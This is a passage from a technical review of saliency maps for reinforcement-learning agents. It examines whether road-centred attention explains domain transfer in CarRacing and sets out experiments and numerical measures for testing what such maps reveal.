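CycleGAN is the clearest problem for the explanation. Xing and colleagues describe its saliency map as diffuse and edge-following, yet its mean transfer ratio is 0.993, against 0.968 for LUSR. (The published table gives its C2 ratio as 0.96, but the scores give 0.947; with the published ratios the mean would be 0.995.) The gap is small, and without figures for the spread between models, CycleGAN can't safely be ranked above LUSR. But if attention to the edges made transfer difficult, CycleGAN's score should have dropped noticeably somewhere, and its largest drop was about 5 per cent.

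LUSR has the higher average score in the target domains, 779 points against 704, but it also led in the source domain, 805 to 709. Its lead therefore reflects better driving in general rather than better transfer.

CycleGAN succeeded because its translator repaints each target frame before the policy receives it, turning red grass green again and restoring the contrast the edge had in training. A policy that relied only on the edges could therefore transfer without losing performance.

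The edge explanation may have been meant only for agents without a translator. That restriction is fair, but LUSR's encoder does a similar job to a translator. Training pushes the encoder to leave the grass colour out of g. To the extent that it succeeds, the policy receives the same 16 numbers on red grass as on green and steers the same way, whichever pixels those numbers depend on. The encoder's training could then explain the good transfer by itself, and the centred map might be a side effect.

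Despite this map, the LUSR agent may still use the edges of the road. The domain-general part has to represent the road's shape, which only the edges reveal on a plain grey surface. The calculation for a plain road showed that an agent using only the edges can produce a blur-based map that is brightest in the middle.

Telling these possibilities apart would require agents with the same kind of encoder but different saliency maps, or with similar maps but different encoders. In the 2021 comparison, only one agent had a centred map, and it was also the only one whose encoder split its representation. Later research on recoloured CarRacing has continued to work directly on the representation. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* both describe ways to make the latent representations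 of separately trained agents compatible, so that an encoder trained with one background colour can work with a controller trained with another.

### DARLA copes with new colours and fails on patterns

The results for DARLA at β = 30 are also hard to explain by the proposed mechanism. This agent kept 98, 96 and 95 per cent of its source score in B1, B2 and C2, where only the colours changed, but scored below zero in B3, B4 and C1, which also have added patterns. If it struggled with the contrast between road and grass, the colour changes alone should have hurt it, because edge contrast should matter most in those conditions.

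The comparison is imperfect because B3 and B4 have colour changes of their own, which may weaken the edges more than those of B1 and B2. The other rows of the table make that unlikely. At β = 100, DARLA did better in B3 than in B2, with ratios of 0.58 and 0.27, as did VAE-Embedding, with 0.59 and 0.35. The edges in B3 have the same contrast for every agent, so differences in edge contrast alone cannot explain why B3 was much harder than B2 for one of these agents and easier for the other two.

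The explanation could still hold if the agents use different colour channels to detect the edges, as in the example with red and green grass. But the maps do not show which channel an agent uses, so the explanation would then not come from the maps.

The patterns may have a simpler explanation. DARLA's policy acts on the whole latent vector, and a red blob in the image can change that vector even when the edges of the road are intact. When they introduce DARLA, Xing and colleagues similarly argue that its representation retains domain-specific features, whose effect on the policy does not carry over to other domains. They do not say which images they used to train the DARLA encoder, but if none contained a blob, the failure is unsurprising.

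### What the five example maps can support

Xing and colleagues judge by eye, from example frames, how centred or diffuse the maps are, and give no numerical measure. They do not explain how they chose those frames. They also do not state the width of the blur, the width of the mask or the spacing of the test points, all of which affect how a map looks.

Other records of the project do not fill these gaps. The instructions for the code that KarlXing published explain how to train the encoder, train the policy and evaluate the finished agent, but not how to produce saliency maps. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Brain using Machine Learning and Enhancing Machine Learning with Neuroscience* (Xing, 2023), reprints the tables, the figure and the "may explain" sentence but adds no settings.

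It would also be useful to know how the maps were scaled for display. In their 2022 work on faster saliency maps, Xing and colleagues divided every map by its own largest value, so the brightest point was always 1. If they did the same in 2021, the scaling could explain part of the difference between centred and diffuse maps. For example, two agents might both have a background saliency of 0.02, with a peak of 1.0 for the first and 0.04 for the second. After scaling, the first agent's background would stay at 0.02, which looks black, while the second's would rise to 0.5 and fill the frame with colour. The second agent would appear to attend to everything, even though blurring the background affects both agents equally.

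It is also unclear which version of DARLA the map shows. The score table lists three, with β at 10, 30 and 100, but the figure has only one map, labelled "DARLA". The code's instructions mention a beta of 10, but that setting is for LUSR's own encoder. The three versions transfer very differently, with transfer ratios in B2 ranging from about 0.3 to 0.96.

The text and caption also do not state whether the frames came from the source domain or a target domain, and this affects the argument more than any other missing detail. Only a map from the source domain could be used to predict transfer. In a target domain, the agent may already be failing, perhaps because its encoder is receiving colours it cannot handle. A diffuse map could then be a symptom of poor transfer rather than evidence of its cause.

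Even without these problems, and with a reliable score for how centred each map was, five agents would be very few. A rank correlation among five agents gets below the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 only if it is perfect. Five agents can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways. If attention had nothing to do with transfer, every order would be equally likely, and the order by map would perfectly match or reverse the order by transfer 2 times in 120, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.017. Four other orders differ from a perfect match by one swap of neighbours, and four more differ from a perfect reversal in the same way, so a result with one such swap has a p-value of 10/120, or 0.083.

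The 2021 result is imperfect because LUSR, the agent with the most centred map, comes second by mean transfer ratio. The other four maps are described only as more diffuse, so there is no full ranking to correlate with transfer. LUSR does come first by raw target score, but an agent picked at random would have a one in five chance of doing the same. Leaving out CycleGAN because of its translator weakens the evidence further, since with four agents even a perfect order has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

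The experiment could have supplied more data. Three models for each of the seven rows in the table would make 21 trained policies. Averaging a saliency measure over many frames for each policy would have shown whether models trained the same way have similar maps. Models from one method are likely to resemble each other, so the 21 would not be independent cases, but one could still compare the differences between methods with the differences within them.

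### Later tests of LUSR

The saliency maps were meant to explain why LUSR transfers better than the other methods. Other groups have since used LUSR as a baseline for their own methods, and its advantage has not held up well.

Hearn, Jayanthi and Ha (2022), in *Unified State Representation Learning under Data Augmentation*, tested LUSR on a simulated two-legged walker. LUSR scored 374 in training, 273 with a recoloured background and platform, and 150 when the walker's colour changed too. It scored 165 with a video playing behind the walker and 43 with a video over the whole backdrop. A competing method, SVEA, scored 892 in training and 871 under the harder colour change. Hearn and colleagues blame the images used to train LUSR's encoder, which come from a policy that acts at random. The encoder is then frozen while the agent learns to walk and reaches positions that a random policy never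 produces.

In *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested LUSR on a much harder problem, a game called Hunter where every object looks completely new in the target domain. They gave LUSR's encoder half a million frames from each domain, and its mean transfer ratio was still −0.1. They also found that the domain-specific part of the vector contained object positions, which the policy needs and which the forward cycle is meant to keep out of that part. The clean separation in the CarRacing pictures evidently does not hold in every environment.

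*Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer* (2024) comes closest to repeating the original comparison, with LUSR, DARLA, CURL and CycleGAN among its baselines in CARLA. The agents trained at clear noon and were tested in hard rain, a clear sunset, a wet cloudy sunset and a sunset with soft rain. LUSR fell from 1,997 points to 776 in hard rain, even though hard rain was one of the two conditions that supplied images for the encoders. It kept its full score at the clear sunset but less than a third of it in the other two conditions. The mean transfer ratios below are calculated from the scores in both studies.

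| Method | 2021, CarRacing (six targets) | 2021, CARLA (two targets) | 2024, CARLA (four targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| LUSR | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| DARLA (β = 30 in CarRacing) | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| CURL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The 2024 order is the exact reverse of the CarRacing order. Some of the reversal comes from using a ratio, which DARLA's low source score of 1,207 inflates. By average target score, LUSR comes second with 993 points, just behind CURL with 1,038. The setup also differed. In 2024 the encoders trained on 10,000 images per weather condition, the reward was new, and the researchers were promoting their own method, which kept 94 per cent of its score on average.

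Still, CURL went from almost total failure to the best ratio of the four, so its poor result in 2021 can't be inherent to contrastive training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Carl-Lead* that a contrastive objective helped a CARLA agent that perceives the road with a laser scanner. On a roundabout not seen in training, the agent succeeded in 85.5 per cent of trials with this objective and 69.5 per cent without it, although this tested a new road layout rather than a change in the scene's appearance.

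The agents in these later studies are newly trained, and their saliency maps might look nothing like those of 2021, so the agents' scores do not refute a link between centred attention and transfer. The scores show how much the transfer of a single method can vary with the task, the training images and the change in appearance. A map from one LUSR agent in CarRacing therefore cannot represent LUSR agents in general.

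## When a saliency map misleads about what an agent relies on

The LUSR agent's saliency map is brightest in the middle of the road, but this alone doesn't establish that the agent uses that area to steer. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test conclusions drawn from saliency maps. They then tested three of their own by changing the game and checking whether the saliency changed as expected.

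### How often researchers test what they see in a map

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. The claims came from 11 papers in a set of 90. All 46 treat the bright regions as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

In one of the three tests, researchers suspected that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. In another, researchers turned a formation in *Space Invaders* upside down, and the agent kept its old strategy and failed. In the third, researchers suspected that a *Seaquest* agent had not learned to surface for air, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. All three tests supported the original interpretation.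 The survey shows that researchers rarely test such claims, but not that the claims are usually wrong.

Eight of the 46 claims come from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, including the ones about the Pong kill shot and the Breakout tunnel. Another comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who noticed in 2018 that one of their CarRacing agents attended little to the road and almost not at all to the engine indicator, while a second agent did the opposite. They attributed this to the first agent's continuous actions. The difference between no braking and braking at 0.3 matters a lot to how a car drives, but it may be too small numerically for the network to learn in training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

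Some claims could not be tested at all. One paper describes a *Seaquest* agent that notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would prove this false. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

{concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. Written this way, the claim predicts what should happen when the tunnel is somewhere else.

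### Changing the pixels and changing the game

A game records its state, such as the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick, and draws an image from it. The network turns that image into an action. To make a saliency map, a researcher alters the drawn image but not the game's state, and the altered image may be one that the game could never produce.

A state intervention changes the game's stored state, and the game then draws the new image as usual. The researcher can also let the game continue and watch what the agent does. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that allows such interventions.

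A distortion is a change to the pixels alone. A state intervention can preserve the concept under study. For example, mirroring a Breakout screen still leaves a tunnel. A state intervention can also be "fat-handed", meaning it changes more than the researcher intended. Moving the player, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. For each altered state, they computed a gradient map, a blur-based map and an object map, which is made by covering whole objects with the background colour.

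In Breakout, the agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the bricks. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have responded to the tunnel wherever it was.

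This counts against the general claim, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in the one place where it usually digs them. If so, the map was accurate and only the interpretation was too broad. The experiment also measured saliency, not how the agent played, so it doesn't show whether the agent still sent the ball towards the moved tunnel.

In the maze game Amidar, the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its usual route it was. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 games for 1,000 steps each. For each change, they correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency on the score, both relative to normal play.

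| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agents did worse to differing degrees, typically because they died early, yet the saliency on the score stayed close to its usual pattern. Even the highest correlation, 0.274, accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The main text describes only one of the object-map correlations as significant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are consistent with counting each of 1,000 time steps as a separate observation. Successive steps of a game are far from independent, so the size of the correlations is a better guide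 than their significance. Some of the correlation may also be artificial, because the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

Changing the score did affect how the agent played, as the map suggested, but the map could not show which changes would do the most harm. The experiment also does not prove that the agent used the score to navigate, because an unfamiliar score, such as one that jumps about or counts down, might be enough to disrupt a network.

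The third case began with an impression that enemies looked brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player, which would mean a negative correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, the correlation ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were all close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

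Atrey and colleagues report the same lack of correlation for blur-based maps, but the results in their appendix are less clear-cut. In normal play, all five enemies had negative correlations, from −0.19 to −0.32, with very small p-values, so the impression had some basis. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one kept a significant correlation, of −0.126. The original pattern may have come from something that tends to go with closeness, such as which part of the maze the player is in. The researchers did not measure whether the agent still dodged the enemies they moved, so it may still avoid them well.

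Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them. This is compatible with the hint-pixel test, in which the maps exposed a cue that the researchers had planted. Atrey and colleagues studied two games and one training algorithm, and their evidence does not explain why a map misleads, though other experiments have identified several causes.

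### Altered images unlike any seen in training

Training shapes a network's output only for the kinds of image it is trained on. If a researcher covers part of the frame with something the game would never draw, the output may change because the image is unfamiliar, not because the covered part mattered. For example, Dai and colleagues' robot arms treated a blurred spot as their target. In a more extreme example, from *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues' agents sometimes gave a higher value to a completely obscured screen than to the real one.

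The benchmark compares five saliency methods on agents trained to play four Atari games. Its insertion test obscures every pixel, then uncovers 84 at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the agent's output should soon recover. The score is the area under the recovery curve, averaged over 1,000 frames.

Pixels can be obscured in different ways, both when making the map and when testing it. The scores below are for the agent's value estimate in Pac-Man.

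| How the map was made | Tested with black pixels | Tested with random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blurred patches | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The map made with black patches is by far the best in one column and worse than a random map in the other, and the map made with grey patches has the reverse result. Each map mostly shows how the agent reacts to the patch colour used to make it. The blur-based method, which Xing and colleagues used in CarRacing, scores close to the random map in both columns. In the other three games, it beat the random map only modestly under the black test.

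The insertion test has the same weakness as the maps, because a mostly black screen with a few visible pixels is also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the test itself may cause a low score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this is a general problem with models trained on labelled data, where the ranking of saliency methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which evaluates methods on image classifiers, runs its tests with two kinds of replacement.

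Tests of whole inputs seem less likely to mislead than tests of small image regions. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a robot-arm policy that receives two camera views, joint readings and a written instruction. They replaced one whole input at a time during one phase of a task, using an average image, plain grey, blur or noise. The rankings of the inputs were similar across the four replacements, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. It may be safer to conclude that a driving agent needs its camera in a bend than that it needs a particular patch of verge.

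### Redundant cues that hide each other

If an agent can steer by either edge of the road alone, its output changes only when both edges are blurred. A method that blurs one small patch at a time therefore leaves both edges dark on the saliency map, unless the patch reaches both.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a cue's effect over every combination of the other cues. Here the left and right edges each contribute 0 when the other is visible and 1 when it isn't, so each gets a value of 0.5. Computing these averages takes many more runs.

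Kim and Park used Shapley values and measured how much redundancy between inputs hides an input's effect. They took 1,046 pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap, each with one input from an earlier phase of a task and one from a later phase. Supplying the later input raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier input was intact and by 8.2 points, 3.3 times as much, when the earlier input was replaced. The ratio is exaggerated because they selected pairs for which a preliminary test suggested overlap, but 38 such pairs still overlapped on average in fresh runs.

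The same study compared two ways of ranking inputs by importance. The first uses the immediate change in the robot's action, which is essentially what a saliency map measures. The second reruns the whole task with inputs missing. When the researchers replaced the top-ranked inputs, the loss of success, summarised as an area under a curve, was 0.670 for the first ranking, 0.810 for the second and 0.278 for a random one. At least for this policy, the immediate change is a useful but incomplete guide to which inputs matter.

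An agent that receives the same information in two forms may still depend on only one of them. Dai and colleagues made their Jaco robot arm invisible to agents that normally reached almost every target. One agent received joint readings and had trained with randomly changing colours and textures, and its success rate fell only from 99 to 92 per cent. Another received the same joint readings but had trained with ordinary visuals, and it failed almost completely. It had apparently learned to depend on seeing the arm, although the unfamiliar images may also have contributed to its failure.

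A third Jaco agent had randomised training but no joint readings, so it had to find the arm by sight. Its success rate fell from 65 per cent to under 1 per cent when the arm vanished, yet the saliency around the arm was so faint that a viewer could easily have missed it. When a red cube appeared as a distraction, the saliency map of one of two other agents was bright on the cube and the other's was almost dark there, but both agents' success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points.

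Redundancy can matter for transfer in particular, because a cue the agent can do without in the source domain may be essential in the target domain. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated human arm had to press one of four buttons. When the buttons never moved, the agent could rely on its joint readings and attended little to the buttons. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres attended to them significantly more. A saliency map of an agent trained on fixed buttons would not show that it needed to see the buttons once they moved.

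### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully. Many of the others produced sensible-looking maps for networks that could only guess.

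A saliency map can mislead because some methods copy the image into the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird stays visible no matter how many of the network's layers are random. A road also has strong outlines, so a map that traces its edges might come from the image and show little about what the agent relies on.

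Researchers disagree about how much the check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned it using images with several objects, only one of which determines the answer. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then passed, which suggests that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro reject the claim that guided backpropagation merely detects edges, at least for game-playing agents. However, they base this on inspecting maps of trained and barely trained agents, and they list no test with random weights.

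Huber and colleagues ran that test on Atari agents. For most of the perturbation methods, the maps changed clearly as the layers were randomised. The blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues was an exception, because its maps changed relatively little when the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's choice, was randomised. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly helped. Measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

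A short calculation suggests why the sum matters. Let δ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the matrix of output weights. The logits change by Wδ, so the saliency is ½‖Wδ‖². If random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ² replace the weights, the average saliency is

½mσ²‖δ‖²,

where m is the number of outputs. On average, the random agent's map is simply a map of how far the hidden layer moves. If the trained agent's map looks the same, it mostly shows where the hidden layer reacts to blur and reveals little about how the agent turns that reaction into actions.

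With normally distributed weights, the saliency at each point scatters around this average by a fraction √(2/m). That is 33 per cent for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, 82 per cent for CarRacing's steering, gas and brake, and 141 per cent for a single output. So when the weights are random, adding up fewer outputs scrambles the map more. A CarRacing map based on the three actions should be less vulnerable than an Atari map, but one measured on a latent representation of 16 numbers, with 35 per cent scatter, would be about as vulnerable.

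Xing and colleagues do not report this check, but it would be easy to run on the LUSR agent. A researcher could keep the trained encoder, randomise the policy and draw the map again. If the map were still centred on the road, the encoder would be responsible, and the map would show little about how the policy had learned to steer.

### Saliency methods that disagree

Different saliency methods can also highlight different things for the same agent. In *Seaquest*, Rosynski and colleagues found that guided backpropagation highlighted the oxygen bar and the divers the agent had collected. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the activity of a convolutional layer, missed both. In *Breakout*, guided backpropagation highlighted the agent's paddle weakly. Grad-CAM showed the paddle more clearly but missed the place where the ball was about to break through the bricks.

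Some saliency methods disagree because they measure different things. The SARFA method marks regions that affect the chosen action more than the other actions. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never marked the game's score as relevant, while the other methods regularly did. The score affects the agent's value estimate but may have little effect on which way it moves, so both kinds of map can be correct.

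Any claim about an agent's attention therefore depends partly on the saliency method. The LUSR agent's map centres on the road under one method, whose settings Xing and colleagues did not publish. A gradient map of the same agent might trace the edges. Averaging helps to some extent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that its main Atari results held under four saliency methods once it summed saliency over whole objects and many frames.

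### A testable form of the road-centre claim

On a plain grey road, only the difference in colour between road and grass reveals where the road is, so no agent can ignore that difference altogether. An agent could, however, recognise the grey of the road itself, whatever colour lies beside it. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim might then read:

If the middle of the road is salient, the agent has learned to recognise the road by its own surface, so it steers the same way when the grass changes colour.

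Xing and colleagues tested only the last part, by recolouring the grass. The LUSR agent passed, but so did the CycleGAN agent with its diffuse map, and LUSR's encoder had already trained on recoloured frames. Recolouring the road instead of the grass would reveal more. An agent that recognises the road by its greyness should do worse on a brown road than on grey tarmac between red verges. If an agent does equally well on both, either it does not rely on the road being grey or its encoder has removed the road's colour too.

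Shifting the road would test whether the saliency follows it. The camera in CarRacing follows the car, and a competent agent keeps the car on the road, so the middle of the road is usually near the middle of the image. A researcher could pause the game, move the track a few pixels sideways under the car and draw a new saliency map. If the bright region moves with the road, the result supports the first part of the claim. If it stays in place, the agent attends to a fixed part of the image, and "the centre of the road" is the wrong description. The shift should be no larger than the car's normal drift, so that the agent still sees a familiar scene.

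The same shift can measure how much the steering depends on the colour of the grass. For the agent that steers by αp + (1 − α)g, where p comes from the grey surface and g from where the green begins, moving the road by 4 pixels on green grass changes p, g and the steering signal by 4 each. On red grass g is noise, so the signal changes by only 4α on average. Dividing the average change on red grass by the change on green grass gives α. The closer α is to 1, the more the agent relies on the surface rather than the green.

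Erasing an edge of the road would show whether the agent needs it. The game could do this by drawing a gradual fade from grey to green across the border, which would remove the sharp edge but leave the road roughly where it was. If the road is 16 pixels wide and the fade extends 8 pixels to either side of one border, the centre of the grey area moves by only about 0.7 pixels. This is better than painting all the grass on one side grey, which would also make the road look much wider. The fade should be part of the track, so that it stays in place as the car drives past.

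| How the agent finds the road | Left edge faded | Right edge faded | Both faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left edge only | Fails | No change | Fails |
| From both edges together | Worse | Worse | Fails |
| From either edge alone | No change | No change | Fails |
| From the grey surface as a whole | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The researcher has to fade both edges to tell the last two kinds of agent apart. The researcher also needs a control, because a faded border is itself unfamiliar to the agent. One option is to draw a similar grey-green fade in the grass, well away from the road. If that disturbs the steering just as much, the agent is reacting to the unfamiliar picture, and the test has not shown that it needs the edges.

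If the road-centre claim is right, the LUSR agent will behave as in the last row of the table, and the agents with diffuse maps will behave as in one of the other rows. If the LUSR agent instead fails when both edges fade, it was steering by the edges. The width of the blur might then explain the bright centre of its map, and the training of the encoder might explain its good transfer.

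## Measuring attention so that agents can be compared

Xing and colleagues judged by eye, from example maps, that the LUSR agent's attention was both centralised and on the road. With numerical measures, a researcher can score these two properties separately and average over thousands of frames instead of picking a few.

### Four measures of a saliency map

Let pᵢ be the saliency of pixel i divided by the total saliency of the map, so the pᵢ add up to 1. Road share is the sum of pᵢ over the road pixels.

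Researchers who study image classifiers use the same ratio, with an object in place of the road. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) calls it the inside-total relevance ratio, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it relevance mass accuracy. Both papers use it to rank saliency methods, assuming that the classifier relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by painting over either the object or its background with average colours, and the classifier's output fell more sharply when the object was covered. Comparing driving agents instead means taking the saliency method as given and looking for differences between agents, so any fault in the method carries over into the result.

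A large road collects more saliency than a small one even if the agent has no preference for it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues correct for size in this way:

area-corrected road share = road share × (pixels in the image ÷ pixels on the road).

A value of 1 means that road pixels are as salient as the average pixel, and a value of 2 means they are twice as salient.

Entropy measures concentration, wherever the saliency lies:

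H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses this formula to measure how complex an explanation is. A map spread evenly over n pixels has an entropy of ln n, and more concentrated maps have lower entropy.

The mean distance from the centre line is Σ pᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance from pixel i to the nearest point on the line. In a view through the windscreen, dividing dᵢ by half the road's width at the pixel's height in the image makes pixels near the horizon comparable with pixels close to the car.

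Take a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns, with a road in the middle three columns. The road covers 12 of the 36 cells, and its centre line runs up the fifth column. Suppose only four cells have any saliency: 4 in the centre column, 2 in the next column, 1 on the grass two columns from the centre and 1 on the grass four columns from the centre. The total is 8, so the fractions are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the measures are:

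- road share: 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75
- area-corrected road share: 0.75 × 36/12 = 2.25
- entropy: 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 = 1.21
- mean distance: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 2 + 0.125 × 4 = 1.00 column.

The table gives the same measures for five simpler maps on this grid.

| Where the saliency lies | Road share | Area-corrected | Entropy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells in the centre column | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
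| Two cells at the far left, on grass | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 4.00 |
| Evenly over the whole road | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 0.67 |
| Only the two outer columns of the road | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Evenly over the whole image | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 2.22 |

The two maps with an entropy of 0.69 are equally concentrated, although one is entirely on the road and the other entirely off it. The map spread evenly over the road has a perfect road share and a much higher entropy. The map that follows the edges has the same road share but is more concentrated than the even one, so a map can focus on the edges without being diffuse. Only the mean distance measures how close the saliency lies to the centre line, so a high road share alone does not show that the saliency is near the centre of the road.

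The mean distance can also mislead, because a map with half its saliency on the centre line and half on the grass two columns away averages 1.00 column, the same as the edge-following map. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses a related score based on distance from the map's own centre of mass. For a map that follows both edges of a straight road, this centre lies in the middle of the road, where there may be no saliency.

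### Faint backgrounds, extreme pixels and human drivers

All four measures use fractions, so multiplying an agent's saliency by a constant does not change them. A faint background can still affect them. Suppose a CarRacing map has a bright patch of 100 pixels with a saliency of 1 and a background of 0.02 everywhere else. The background looks black, but the saliency of its 9,116 pixels adds up to 182, so the patch has only 35 per cent of the total. Researchers could use the same rule to subtract a background level from every map, and report the measures with and without this step.

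A few extremely bright pixels can cause the opposite problem by dominating the sum. In *Restricting the Flow* (2020), this made plain gradient maps score best for one image classifier when the measure was the share of total saliency inside an object's box. The study used ranks instead. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the fraction of the image's n most salient pixels that fall inside it. The same measure works for a road, with n as the number of road pixels.

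Low entropy does not necessarily indicate a better driver, even among people. In *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 380 people in a simulator and 241 on real roads. The more experienced drivers had lower gaze entropy in both settings. But the researchers cite an earlier study that found the opposite, and note that entropy does not identify the objects a driver looks at.

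### Comparing agents' saliency with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' attention with that of skilled players in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained a network on eye-tracking records from people who had played Atari games almost frame by frame, with time to look carefully. The network predicted where a person would look in any frame, including in situations that only the agents reached. They then made blur-based saliency maps for agents trained with PPO on six games.

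The saliency maps were compared with the predicted human gaze using correlation and KL divergence. Correlation penalises an agent equally for missing what a person looks at and for attending to something else. The KL divergence, Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Pᵢ), with Q for the human and P for the agent, mainly penalises misses. If the person looks only at the ball, an agent with half its saliency on the ball scores 0.69 and an agent with a tenth scores 2.30, regardless of where the rest of its saliency falls. The KL divergence is fairer to the agent, because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it.

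Agents trained in the same way from different random seeds had very similar saliency maps, with an average correlation of 0.924 between pairs. A single agent may therefore represent its training method fairly well when methods are compared, at least for PPO in these games. The training settings have to match, though. In Breakout, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left.

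During training, the average correlation with human gaze rose from 0.170 to 0.320. The untrained networks started above zero because they already responded to visually prominent features. Within each game, similarity to human gaze rose with the score, with an average correlation of 0.813. That figure overstates the link, because any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. Comparing agents trained with other algorithms avoids this problem, and across those agents the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.631 over five games.

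Guo and colleagues came closest to studying transfer when they compared the agents' attention with people's on late-game frames that the agents had never reached. In *Frostbite* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents' attention became less like a person's, perhaps because these frames contained new objects. In one *Montezuma's Revenge* frame, the agent attended to a familiar ladder and missed a new enemy. The agents' attention became more like a person's in *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where familiar objects only became faster and more numerous. The frames came from recordings of human players, so the comparison does not show how well the agents would have played from there.

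An agent can also look at the right object and still play badly. Just before *Ms. Pac-Man* agents lost a life, their attention was more similar to human attention than usual. In one example, the agent attended to the ghost and ran into it anyway. *CR-Eyes* (2026), which compares a different kind of Atari agent with the same gaze records, reports that its agent picked out its own avatar as relevant but could not use this to play well.

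### From a single score to an attention profile

A similarity score does not show which objects an agent attends to. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) tracked named objects in Breakout over six training runs. It divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average for the whole frame, which equals the area-corrected share. The agents first focused on the ball, then increasingly on the paddle, and finally on the corners where they had learned to dig tunnels.

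Beylier, Selder and colleagues extended this idea in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they first posted in November 2025 and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. For an ordinary saliency map, their attention profile is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_{p in o} Sₚ(x),

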